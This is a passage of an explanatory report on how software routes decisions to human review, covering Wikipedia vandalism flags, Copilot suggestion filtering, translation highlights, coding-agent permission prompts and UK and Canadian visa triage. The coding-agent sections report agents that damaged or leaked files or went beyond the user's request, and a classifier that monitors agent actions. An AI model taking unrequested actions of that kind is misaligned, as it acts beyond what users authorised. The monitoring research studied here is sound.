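About 0.8 percent of the scans in GEMINI's extra reviews turned out to show cancer, close to the 1 percent that radiologists found in ordinary screening, and the senior readers still dismissed 96 percent of the AI's flags. A higher threshold would have given them fewer false alarms to dismiss. A lower one would have made the extra reviews more like PRAIM's "normal" tab, where cancers were too rare for most readers to expect one.

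## Field studies in online editing, coding and translation

Few workplaces have the written protocols or years of follow-up that screening programmes have. But software for editing Wikipedia, writing code and translating text records what people do with each suggestion, so researchers can study large numbers of decisions from ordinary work. The records show what people accepted or changed, and much less often whether they were right to do so.

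### Flags on Wikipedia edits

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers check the latest changes for vandalism and other damage. They can revert a bad edit, which restores the earlier version of the page. A tool called RCFilters helps them choose what to check. A machine-learning system, ORES, scores every edit by the probability that it is damaging. RCFilters then flags edits whose score passes a fixed threshold, using yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". Volunteers see only orange and red flags unless they change their settings.

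ORES produces a risk score, not a measure of confidence. RCFilters also prefills nothing and leaves every edit open to review, so it resembles a confidence-adaptive interface only in that the screen changes when a score crosses a threshold.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured the flags' effects on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. They compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold, because flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones and comparing all of them would reveal little about the flags. If the orange threshold is 0.70, for example, RCFilters flags an edit that scores 0.71 but not one that scores 0.69, though the first is hardly worse. The share of edits that volunteers revert should rise smoothly with the score, so if it jumps at exactly 0.70, the flag is the most likely cause.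 This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, suits RCFilters because the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and editors have little control over which side of one their edit falls on.

| Flag | Reverted within 48 hours, just below the threshold | Reverted within 48 hours, just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
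| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% |

In the English edition, volunteers reverted edits just above the orange threshold an estimated nearly twice as often as almost identical edits just below it. The red triangle in Fogliato and colleagues' X-ray experiment had a similar effect on a far smaller group.

The flags may have led volunteers to open bad edits they would otherwise have missed, as the designers intended. They may also have persuaded volunteers to revert acceptable edits, which would be automation bias. TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured the share of reverts that were disputed, meaning that a third editor undid them. If the flags had mostly caused bad reverts, this share should have risen. For edits by people without an account, it fell slightly at the orange threshold, from 3.08 to 2.81 percent.

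That smaller share applies to a larger number of reverts, though. Volunteers reverted 33.5 percent of these edits just below the threshold and 50.2 percent just above it, so a borderline edit was slightly more likely to suffer a disputed revert if it was flagged (about 1.4 percent, compared with 1.0 percent). The measure also misses any bad revert that no third editor noticed.

The jump at the threshold could have occurred because volunteers checked flagged edits more or because they checked unflagged ones less. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare revert rates before and after the tool arrived, but the rates varied too much over time. The study therefore doesn't establish whether Wikipedia's volunteers caught more damage overall.

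### Registered and unregistered editors

When people edit Wikipedia without an account, the list of changes shows their internet address instead of a username. Volunteers tend to be suspicious of such edits, and RCFilters displays the address alongside its own flags.

| Threshold and editor | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
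| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Orange, registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without a flag, volunteers reverted edits by unregistered people two to three times as often as similarly scored edits by registered people. With an orange flag, the rates were nearly equal. The gap narrowed because volunteers reverted many more edits by registered people, not because they were more lenient with unregistered people. TeBlunthuis and colleagues conclude that flags can reduce volunteers' reliance on registration status by drawing attention to damage by people they would otherwise have trusted.

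The pattern reversed at the red threshold, where the flag had a slightly stronger effect on unregistered editors. But on some language editions, bots automatically revert edits with scores that high, so those reverts may account for part of the jump.

The result also did not hold for another sign of inexperience, the lack of a profile page. Committed Wikipedia editors usually create one, and the usernames of editors without one appear in red. Among registered editors, a yellow flag raised the revert rate from 5.6 to 18.1 percent for those without a profile page and from 4.0 to 7.4 percent for those with one. The flag therefore widened the gap between newcomers and established editors, although it narrowed the gap between registered and unregistered people.

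### Hiding suggestions that a programmer would reject

GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, suggests code in grey text when a programmer pauses. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or rejects it by continuing to type. These suggestions are prefilled answers that take time to read, and programmers reject most of them.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, propose hiding a suggestion when the programmer is unlikely to accept it. They call the method conditional suggestion display. Horvitz, who designed LookOut, is one of the four researchers, and the reasoning is much the same. Showing a suggestion costs the programmer time to wait for it and check it. It saves time only if the programmer accepts it, and only if editing it is quicker than writing the code by hand. The two balance when the probability of acceptance is

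P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejection − editing time after acceptance)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 3 seconds to check. Writing the code by hand takes 30 seconds, and fixing the suggestion takes 10 seconds. P* is then 4 / 20, or 0.20, so the tool should hide any suggestion that the programmer is less than 20 percent likely to accept.

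Mozannar and colleagues could not estimate these times well. Their best model explained only 13 percent of the variation in checking time. They therefore applied fixed thresholds to the predicted probability of acceptance instead of calculating P* for each suggestion. The inputs to the prediction include the surrounding code, the suggestion, the programmer's last five actions and Copilot's reported confidence. The tool thus adapts to the programmer's predicted response, and AI confidence is only one input to that prediction.

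The decision has two stages:

1. Before Copilot generates anything, a model looks at the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If it is sure enough of the outcome, it decides at once. A programmer who has just rejected thirty suggestions in a row, for example, will probably reject the next.
2. If that model is unsure, Copilot generates the suggestion, and another model that can also see the suggestion decides whether to show it.

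Deciding early whether to hide a suggestion saves computing time but is less accurate than deciding late. Hiding a suggestion differs from abstention because programmers get no notice of it, although Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that reveals the suggestion.

They tested the method on two weeks of records from 535 Microsoft programmers writing Python, which included 168,807 suggestions. They trained the models on most of the data, then worked out which of the remaining suggestions the tool would have hidden. One setting would have hidden 25.3 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 percent of those. But they had rejected 77.5 percent of all suggestions in the test, so most suggestions hidden at random would also have been ones they rejected. At this setting, the tool would also have avoided generating 12.9 percent of the suggestions.

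A more aggressive setting, which ignored the cost of generating suggestions, hid 52.9 percent of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3 percent of those. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, it would hide 46 of the 225 that programmers accepted, or one in five, while the cautious setting would hide about 13. Mozannar and colleagues estimate that the aggressive setting would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5 to 45.6 percent, but they expect the actual rate to be lower. Their figures imply about 38 percent, since programmers would accept 179 of the 471 suggestions still shown.

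No programmer in the study used the adaptive version, so the test can't show whether hiding suggestions makes people faster, or whether they would check the remaining ones less carefully once they learned that the tool showed only likely successes. A rejected suggestion may also have given someone a useful idea. GitHub later added a simple version to Copilot, and its own data show that such filters raise the acceptance rate. But Mozannar and colleagues say that only a user study could establish a gain in productivity.

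An earlier study of 21 programmers suggests how much useful information such a tool would miss. The programmers reviewed their own sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as thinking or reading documentation. With these labels, which Copilot's usual records do not contain, the accuracy of predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion rose from 62 to 84 percent.

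### Why rewarding acceptance can lower quality

Mozannar and colleagues warn that if a team also used a model of acceptance to choose which suggestion to show, the tool would favour short fragments. Suppose each line of a five-line suggestion has a 90 percent chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others. The whole suggestion then has a 59 percent chance, compared with 90 percent for the first line alone. A tool that maximises acceptance would therefore offer one line at a time, even though the programmer would save more time with all five.

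To test this, the researchers took 164 programming problems with known correct solutions, cut each solution short at every possible point, and checked which piece their acceptance model scored highest. The complete solution was always the most useful choice. But when the model was given the problem and at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token, such as "return". This bias toward short pieces did not appear when the model was given only the problem description. The model was also trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may themselves have been short.

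Acceptance is also a poor measure of correctness. A programmer may accept flawed code because it looks right, or reject good code while thinking about something else. If the prescription tool learned from clicks on "Confirm", it would learn which renewals clinicians approve, including those with unnoticed errors on the short path.

### Highlighting doubtful words in a translation

Many professional translators now edit machine translations instead of starting from an empty page. The whole text is prefilled, and errors may be anywhere in it. Highlighting the doubtful words is a small-scale version of routing, because it directs translators' attention to some parts of a document more than others.

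Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested this with 42 professionals who translate from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them edited the same 64 documents, a mixture of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. The other 18 helped to prepare the highlights or judge the results. For each language, three translators worked with each of four versions:

- No highlights.
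- Highlights on words about which the translation model was uncertain. The software ran the model ten times with random parts switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- Highlights from a separate model that had learned to detect errors from human examples.
- Highlights on words that at least two out of three other professionals had changed when they edited the same text. This was the best case, since no software could produce it.

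Only the version based on the translation model's uncertainty adapted to AI confidence in the usual sense.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and how fast each person normally worked mattered more. After allowing for such differences, the researchers found that highlights sped up the Italian translators but made little difference to the Dutch ones. The effect also varied with the type of text. Compared with a later task without highlights, two-thirds of the translators who had highlights worked more slowly on biomedical abstracts, some taking twice as long, and two-thirds worked faster on social media posts, some by a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators stop to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but quickly fix a highlighted phrase that is merely awkward.

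| Highlights | Share of text edited, Italian | Share of text edited, Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% |
| Error-detection model | 16% | 9% |
| Other translators' changes | 12% | 10% |

Highlights more than doubled editing in Italian and reduced it in Dutch. Sarti and colleagues think cultural differences may play a part, but three people per group is a small sample for that conclusion. If the three Italian translators without highlights happened to be light editors, that would explain much of the contrast.

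Translators edited highlighted text more than the rest, either because it contained more errors or because the highlights prompted changes. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked which text translators edited when they had not seen the highlights. These translators were more likely to edit text that the uncertainty method would have marked than other text, by a factor of 2.75 for Italian and 1.83 for Dutch, so the method had found real problems. Dutch translators who saw the method's highlights edited slightly less text overall, but their ratio was higher, at 2.5. The highlights seem to have drawn their edits towards marked words and away from unmarked ones. Similarly, Levy and colleagues found that clinicians with prefilled labels added fewer terms of their own.

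Other professionals then judged the quality of 148 passages. Editing improved the machine translation in every group, but highlights gave no clear advantage in overall scores. The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, for example by reversing a statement or a number, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these than translators without them.

The uncertainty method marked all 13 planted errors in both languages, which neither of the other two kinds of highlight did. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the errors by hand. The translation model had not generated those words and could be expected to assign them low probability.

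Most translators said highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have missed. Several called them "more of an eye distraction". Even when the highlights were based on other professionals' changes, only one of the six people who worked with them liked them, so more accurate highlights may not be much more welcome. With the planted errors, however, highlights seem to have helped people who noticed no benefit.

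### Approving what a coding agent does

A translator reads the whole text anyway, but many users of coding agents have stopped reading what they approve. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked the user for permission before running most commands. Because the agent had already written each command, the user could approve it with one keystroke, regardless of the AI's confidence or the possible harm.

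According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans in which Claude Code outlines a whole task before starting. Plans may need more correction, or people may find them easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on a single line, while plans and file edits come with richer previews.

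Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, only 3 said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups. People mainly post about failures, so these numbers don't measure how often approval goes wrong.

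*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, and that a tool shouldn't assume they want the same decision in future. Mozannar and colleagues' acceptance model has the same problem with clicks on code suggestions.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026 in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Actions that only read files, and edits within the project that the user can later inspect and undo, go ahead without review. Most other actions go to this second model, which makes a quick and deliberately cautious judgement. If it detects a possible problem, it examines the action again with written reasoning, so doubtful cases get an expanded review from a model instead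 of the user.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges whether an action could do harm and whether the user authorised it, so the mode adapts to predicted risk. Actions the classifier allows run without a human check; Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that it "reviews actions instead of you". When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

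In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It supported the decision with its own experiment, which compared the classifier with people.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew as a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The classifier judged the same commands.

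| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers would have added little as a second check. According to the counts in the table, which were worked out from Anthropic's totals, they stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The quick manual check of low-risk slides in the cervical trial was about as unproductive.

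Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Tiredness or habit could explain the fall, but so could a difference between testers, because people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

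The experiment has weaknesses that favour the classifier. Anthropic sells the product it was testing and defined what counted as dangerous. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and approving prompts helped them finish. Each saw a single dangerous command after a run of harmless ones, which is realistic but makes vigilance difficult. The results cover only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately in March, when an earlier version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. That version also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

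Anthropic then used an AI model to grade harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps partly based on the task, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

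These weaknesses cannot easily explain the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent, but the comparison is between the classifier and people who approve one command after another. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It has not published a comparison with people who see only the few actions that a classifier flags as doubtful.

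### Fewer prompts and rules written in advance

An independent experiment comes closer to that comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions, such as sending messages and booking a ride to the airport. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a lounge pass.

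One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model judged to need approval, including all seven that went too far. Members of the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the tool handled permission | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when the tool asked |
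|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model chose what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

In this study, the AI model removed eight routine prompts and none of the seven excess actions, which is better than a real screening model could be relied on to do. People who saw only the remaining ten prompts still approved the excess actions at least as often as people who had to answer all eighteen. Supporters of confidence-adaptive interfaces expect people to look harder at the difficult cases once a tool has removed the easy ones. Ten prompts may be too few for that benefit to appear, and eighteen too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who faces hundreds.

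The rules offered even less protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant acted. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at the time and 15 ran automatically. The approval rate was high partly because people who most disliked an action had often chosen "never" and saw no prompt about it. This selection effect can't explain why the group blocked fewer excess actions in total, including automatic blocks. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan did not test this.

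An action can go beyond the request without doing harm. Nearly everyone who was asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many would have welcomed the call. Yan initially assigned participants to groups at random but later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which weakens the comparison. The rules didn't clearly save time. Participants who wrote rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the writing, compared with 142 seconds for those who answered every prompt.

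Zhong and colleagues moved most of the review to the end of the task. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of them and decided whether to keep them. It interrupts earlier only when the agent tries to reach sensitive files. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.9 user responses per task without YoloFS and 0.4 with it. A script answered the prompts, so the test measured how often the tool interrupts, not how well people review the final list.

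Experienced users may already be shifting their attention in a similar way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked.

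## Government casework: inspections, disclosures and legal challenges

Visa offices and immigration enforcement teams also use software to separate routine cases from those that need a closer look. Evidence about these tools comes from official descriptions, inspections, court papers and documents that campaigners obtained under freedom-of-information laws. These records often show who sees which label and what each click requires, but seldom whether the decision was right.

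### A visitor visa application in Canada

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using statistical models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. It updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026).

Suppose a woman in Shanghai applies to visit her sister in Toronto. She has to pass two tests. The eligibility test covers whether she meets the conditions for a visit, such as having enough money for the trip. The admissibility test covers security and criminal checks.

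Her application first goes through a set of rules written by officers. *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an account by the Canadian law firm Meurrens Law based on disclosed government files, explains that IRCC's Beijing office drew up these rules from statistics, trends and past cases. Software produced a second set by searching earlier applications for combinations of characteristics that consistently led to approval or refusal. It arranged these rules as a decision tree, so each application follows one path of either-or questions to a single rule.

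If the application counts as routine, perhaps because Canada has approved her for a visit in the past ten years, the tool approves her eligibility. An officer then checks her admissibility and makes the final decision, as IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes. Officers using a similar tool for visitors already in Canada can also overturn the eligibility approval at this stage, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. If the application isn't routine, an officer reviews all of it. The tool can't refuse her or recommend a refusal.

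In the disclosed files, "confidence threshold" refers to how reliably a rule leads to one outcome, so this routing comes close to adapting to confidence. But the model was trained on officers' past decisions, so its confidence is about whether an officer would approve the application. The routing is also one-sided, because a rule that reliably predicted refusal would still send the case to an officer for full review.

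An officer who receives a non-routine file could take the missing approval as a bad sign, much as the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' experiment may have assumed that unmarked terms did not matter. IRCC trains its officers not to make this inference. IRCC also states that, for visitors already in Canada, officers approve most of the applications the tool leaves to them. Neither fact shows how these officers would have decided the same files without the tool.

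For suspected fraud, IRCC has since 2023 used a separate system that looks for patterns in cases where officers have confirmed misuse, for example by verifying that a document was forged. The department uses these patterns to choose applications for further verification, but does not pass the system's output directly to the officers who decide the applications. This should limit confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The patterns can still be skewed, because officers can confirm fraud only in applications they have checked.

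### What "87 percent faster" covers

In briefing notes for a parliamentary committee in 2022, IRCC claimed that officers can assess routine files for eligibility 87 percent faster with the system. The figure covers one stage of the easiest cases. Suppose an officer used to spend ten minutes on eligibility and ten on admissibility. If "87 percent faster" means 87 percent less time, eligibility takes 1.3 minutes and the whole file takes about 43 percent less time. If it means 87 percent more files per hour, eligibility takes about 5.3 minutes and the whole file takes about 23 percent less time. IRCC didn't specify in the notes which it meant, or whether officers spent the time saved on complex files.

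IRCC also says it routinely checks whether the tool's results are consistent with those of applications that get a full human review. This is the right kind of check for a short path, but the department gives no figures and doesn't say whether reviewing officers know what the tool decided. Even perfect consistency would show only that the tool reproduces officers' decisions, including their mistakes.

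Canada requires its departments to complete an impact assessment for such systems. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* describes the assessment as a questionnaire that rates how much a system could affect people and sets safeguards to match. IRCC published the one for its visitor visa tool in January 2022, almost four years after it began using the tool. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) comes with a 2018 peer review by the National Research Council, which predates both the updated models and the federal directive on automated decisions. IRCC acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires.

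Outsiders have struggled to learn more. For *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, Nalbandian (2021) sought interviews with staff at IRCC and Canada's refugee board. Of the 198 people she contacted, 89 percent did not take part, and 33 percent cited fear of sharing confidential information. IRCC also keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

In *Luk v Canada* (2024), a Federal Court judge held that the department's use of algorithms or AI to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness, Meurrens Law reports. The ruling provides no evidence about how often the tools approve the wrong people.

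### The UK's red, amber and green ratings

In 2015, the UK Home Office introduced its Streaming Tool, which rated the risk of each visa application, rather than confidence in the assessment, as green, amber or red. The rating determined how closely a caseworker examined the application. Red applications called for more time, and a caseworker who wanted to approve one had to justify the decision to a more senior officer, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020).

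The Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one automatically got a red rating. For other applicants, nationality could contribute to a red or amber rating alongside other factors. UK equality law normally forbids such treatment, but a minister can authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities. The authorisation allowed caseworkers to examine applications more rigorously, but not to count the rating against the applicant.

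In 2020, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with help from Foxglove, a legal non-profit. They argued that caseworkers who saw a red rating would give more weight to evidence against the applicant. To support this, they cited approval rates of about 99.5 percent for green applications and 48.59 percent for red ones.

That gap in approval rates can't prove confirmation bias, because a tool that sorted applications well would also produce a large gap. A better test would compare applications just either side of the line between two ratings, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues did with Wikipedia edits. The Home Office could also have asked caseworkers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the ratings.

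The challengers also said that a 2017 inspection report had found the tool to be a "de facto decision-making tool". In *An inspection of visit visa operations*, Neal (2023), a later chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes that finding more cautiously, as a concern that the tool might become one.

No court ruled on any of this. In August 2020, before the hearing, government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. They denied that the tool was discriminatory.

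### How a rating can sustain itself

The legal challenge also alleged a feedback loop. A nationality could be added to the suspect list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as people overstaying or working without permission.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Home Office lists any nationality with more than 80 adverse events per 1,000 applications. Applicants from two countries are equally reliable, and under ordinary scrutiny each country has 70 adverse events per 1,000, all of them refusals. One year, a fraud ring that sells forged bank statements raises the first country's figure to 90, and the Home Office lists it. Its applicants now get red ratings, and caseworkers refuse 120 in every 1,000. The police break up the fraud ring, but the country stays on the list because 120 is above 80. The second country stays at 70 and is never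 listed.

Some of the extra refusals may be correct, since closer scrutiny can uncover real problems. But caseworkers might have found just as many problems in applications from the second country if they had looked as hard. The count of adverse events therefore depends partly on how applicants behave and partly on how closely officials look. To separate these effects, the Home Office could give a random sample of applicants from every country the same scrutiny, without showing caseworkers a rating. It would then use only those results to update the list.

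### From risk ratings to complexity labels

After withdrawing the Streaming Tool, the Home Office stopped rating applications by risk and began sorting them by complexity. Staff checked each application by hand for four attributes:

- Travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in most other European countries, in the past five years.
- A trip that costs no more than a tenth of the applicant's annual income.
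- An applicant or sponsor who has been in work for the past two years.
- A planned stay of less than a month.

An application with at least three of these was "non-complex" and went to an administrative officer, the more junior grade. The rest were "complex" and went to an executive officer. The first version did not use nationality, but a list of nationalities for closer scrutiny returned in October 2021. A month later, the Home Office partly automated the process with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

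CARS checks applications against fixed rules and a set of risk profiles, some of which combine nationality with details such as where a person applied. It doesn't estimate confidence. A "complex" application may be easy to decide, such as one from a wealthy retired couple who have never been to Europe and are planning a six-week tour.

Neal's inspectors examined the system in December 2022 and January 2023. They found 41 profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to the complex queue. Most were narrow, but one was likely to match a large number of people. The Home Office justified that profile by noting that about 6 percent of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. The profile did not include instructions on what officers should check. The Home Office replied that review by an executive officer was itself additional scrutiny.

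Overall, the inspectors judged that the system appeared to comply with equality law. A feedback loop is still possible, however. A nationality could be added to the new list because of asylum claims, or because of high refusal rates under two immigration rules on false information and deception. These refusals are better evidence of abuse than refusals in general, but officers still find more deception where they look harder for it.

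### What staff did with the labels

Under Home Office policy, the label was supposed to decide who handled an application but not affect the outcome. Executive officers told the inspectors that they did not look at the routing result, and the inspectors saw nothing to contradict them. One manager said that under the old system red had meant refuse and green had meant issue, and that the new labels had less influence.

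Inspectors also read 100 randomly chosen files. In 81, they found no evidence that routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19, the officer had written that they had taken the routing result into account. Staff said this was standard wording, and the Home Office said it needed the note to show that an officer of the correct grade had made the decision.

This is weak evidence that the labels had no influence. People can be swayed without noticing, and a case file won't show that influence. Executive officers also received only complex cases, so they knew the label whether or not they opened the routing result.

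Staff at some centres had added their own routing rules. At one, staff noticed that administrative officers often passed on non-complex applications from certain visa application centres, so they began sending all applications from those centres straight to executive officers, regardless of the CARS result. This could create another loop, because nobody would find out whether the junior officers could have handled later applications. Another practice was to send applications from first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not be satisfied that this had a legal basis. One centre kept a shared digital notebook that the inspectors considered a set of unofficial risk profiles.

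#### Doubts that count against the target

Administrative officers told inspectors that they either issued the visa or passed the case to an executive officer. Their target was 40 to 50 applications a day, or about 9 to 11 minutes each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Executive officers had a target of 25, or 18 minutes each. Cases that administrative officers passed on did not count toward their daily target, so those with doubts had a reason to approve.

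They did pass many cases on. The figures below cover 6,280 applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022.

| Route | Applications | Took more than 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 7% |
| Complex | 2,660 | 48% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 66% |

About one in seven applications that started as non-complex later moved to the complex queue. In Liverpool, administrative officers said they did not hear what happened to these cases, so they couldn't learn whether their doubts had been justified. In Croydon, a senior caseworker confirmed that a case was complex before it moved.

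The applicants who faced delays had paid the same standard fee as everyone else. Sargeant and colleagues object to this kind of two-track process when it results from a tool abstaining on uncertain cases. It can arise just as easily when the tool measures complexity.

#### Checking only before an approval

Some risk profiles called for extra checks before a decision, such as verifying documents or interviewing the applicant. A manager told inspectors that the checks on applicants of one nationality had created too much work, so an officer now looked at those applications first. The officer sent the applications they intended to approve to the checking team and refused the others without the checks. A senior manager had reportedly agreed to this departure from policy.

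The change reduced the work, but it meant that a check could turn an approval into a refusal and never the reverse. For example, if an officer wrongly suspects that a bank statement is forged, the officer refuses the visa under the new procedure without anyone contacting the bank. Under the original procedure, the bank might have confirmed that the statement was real.

### Which mistakes the Home Office could find

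Inspectors judged that CARS had routed 96 of the 100 sampled applications correctly. Three others started on the correct route but should later have moved, and one went to the wrong queue. Some officers trusted the system less. They reported increasing errors by the staff who upload applications and enter details such as income by hand, and one officer had "no faith" in the results. Uploaders had daily targets of 50 applications in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one said they were only looking for trigger words.

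"Correct" here means that the application followed the routing rules. An application can reach the right queue and still get the wrong decision, so the 96 percent figure does not measure the accuracy of visa decisions.

Policy called for daily reviews of 10 percent of decisions, both complex and non-complex. Centres did fewer when many new staff arrived, which is when mistakes are probably most common. In the inspectors' sample, a manager or colleague had reviewed 16 decisions, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of those reviews. The Home Office disputed some of their criticisms.

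The Home Office also had teams that investigated cases where a person had received a visa and then claimed asylum, applied to stay or broken the conditions of the visit. These teams checked whether the decision to issue the visa had been right, and could use their findings to improve CARS. They had no comparable source of information about wrongful refusals, because a wrongly refused visitor stays at home and has no chance to show that they would have kept to the conditions.

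If the Home Office learns mainly from bad approvals, it will probably add scrutiny after each one. In Croydon, routing led the checking team to find 80 to 100 forged documents in one week, notably more than before CARS. This is good evidence that the extra checks found real fraud, but it doesn't show how many honest applicants had to wait for the same checks or how many forgeries passed through the non-complex queue.

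The inspectors found little evidence that existing checks on CARS were sufficient. To measure mistakes in both directions, the department could have two officers decide the same random sample of applications without seeing the label or each other's answer. If they disagreed on 10 percent of applications, one of them would be wrong each time, so their average error rate would be at least 5 percent. It could be higher, because both might make the same mistake.

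### Accepting and rejecting in enforcement casework

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) for people who may have no right to be in the UK. It searches case records using rules written by staff, recommends a next step in enforcement and ranks the cases by priority. It uses no machine learning and has no measure of confidence. For each recommendation, a caseworker clicks "accept" or "reject", and some versions also allow "on hold".

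Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes these tools' training manuals, which the campaign group and others obtained through information requests. The most detailed description of what staff click concerns cases where they are preparing someone's removal from the UK.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason required | No | Yes, from a menu |
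| Further explanation | None | Optional text box |
| Update other systems | To make the action happen | To stop the tool from recommending it again |
| Time to change the answer | 5 days | 20 days |

Caseworkers have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. According to the manuals, these explanations help the Home Office find faults in the rules or the data. That is sensible, but the Home Office would learn just as much from knowing why caseworkers accepted a recommendation that later proved wrong.

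It is less clear whether rejecting a recommendation takes more work overall than accepting one. The menu includes "reason not listed", so giving a reason may take only a few seconds. The Home Office says that accepting a recommendation doesn't make the action happen, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system. That could take longer than recording a rejection. The manuals don't give times for either task.

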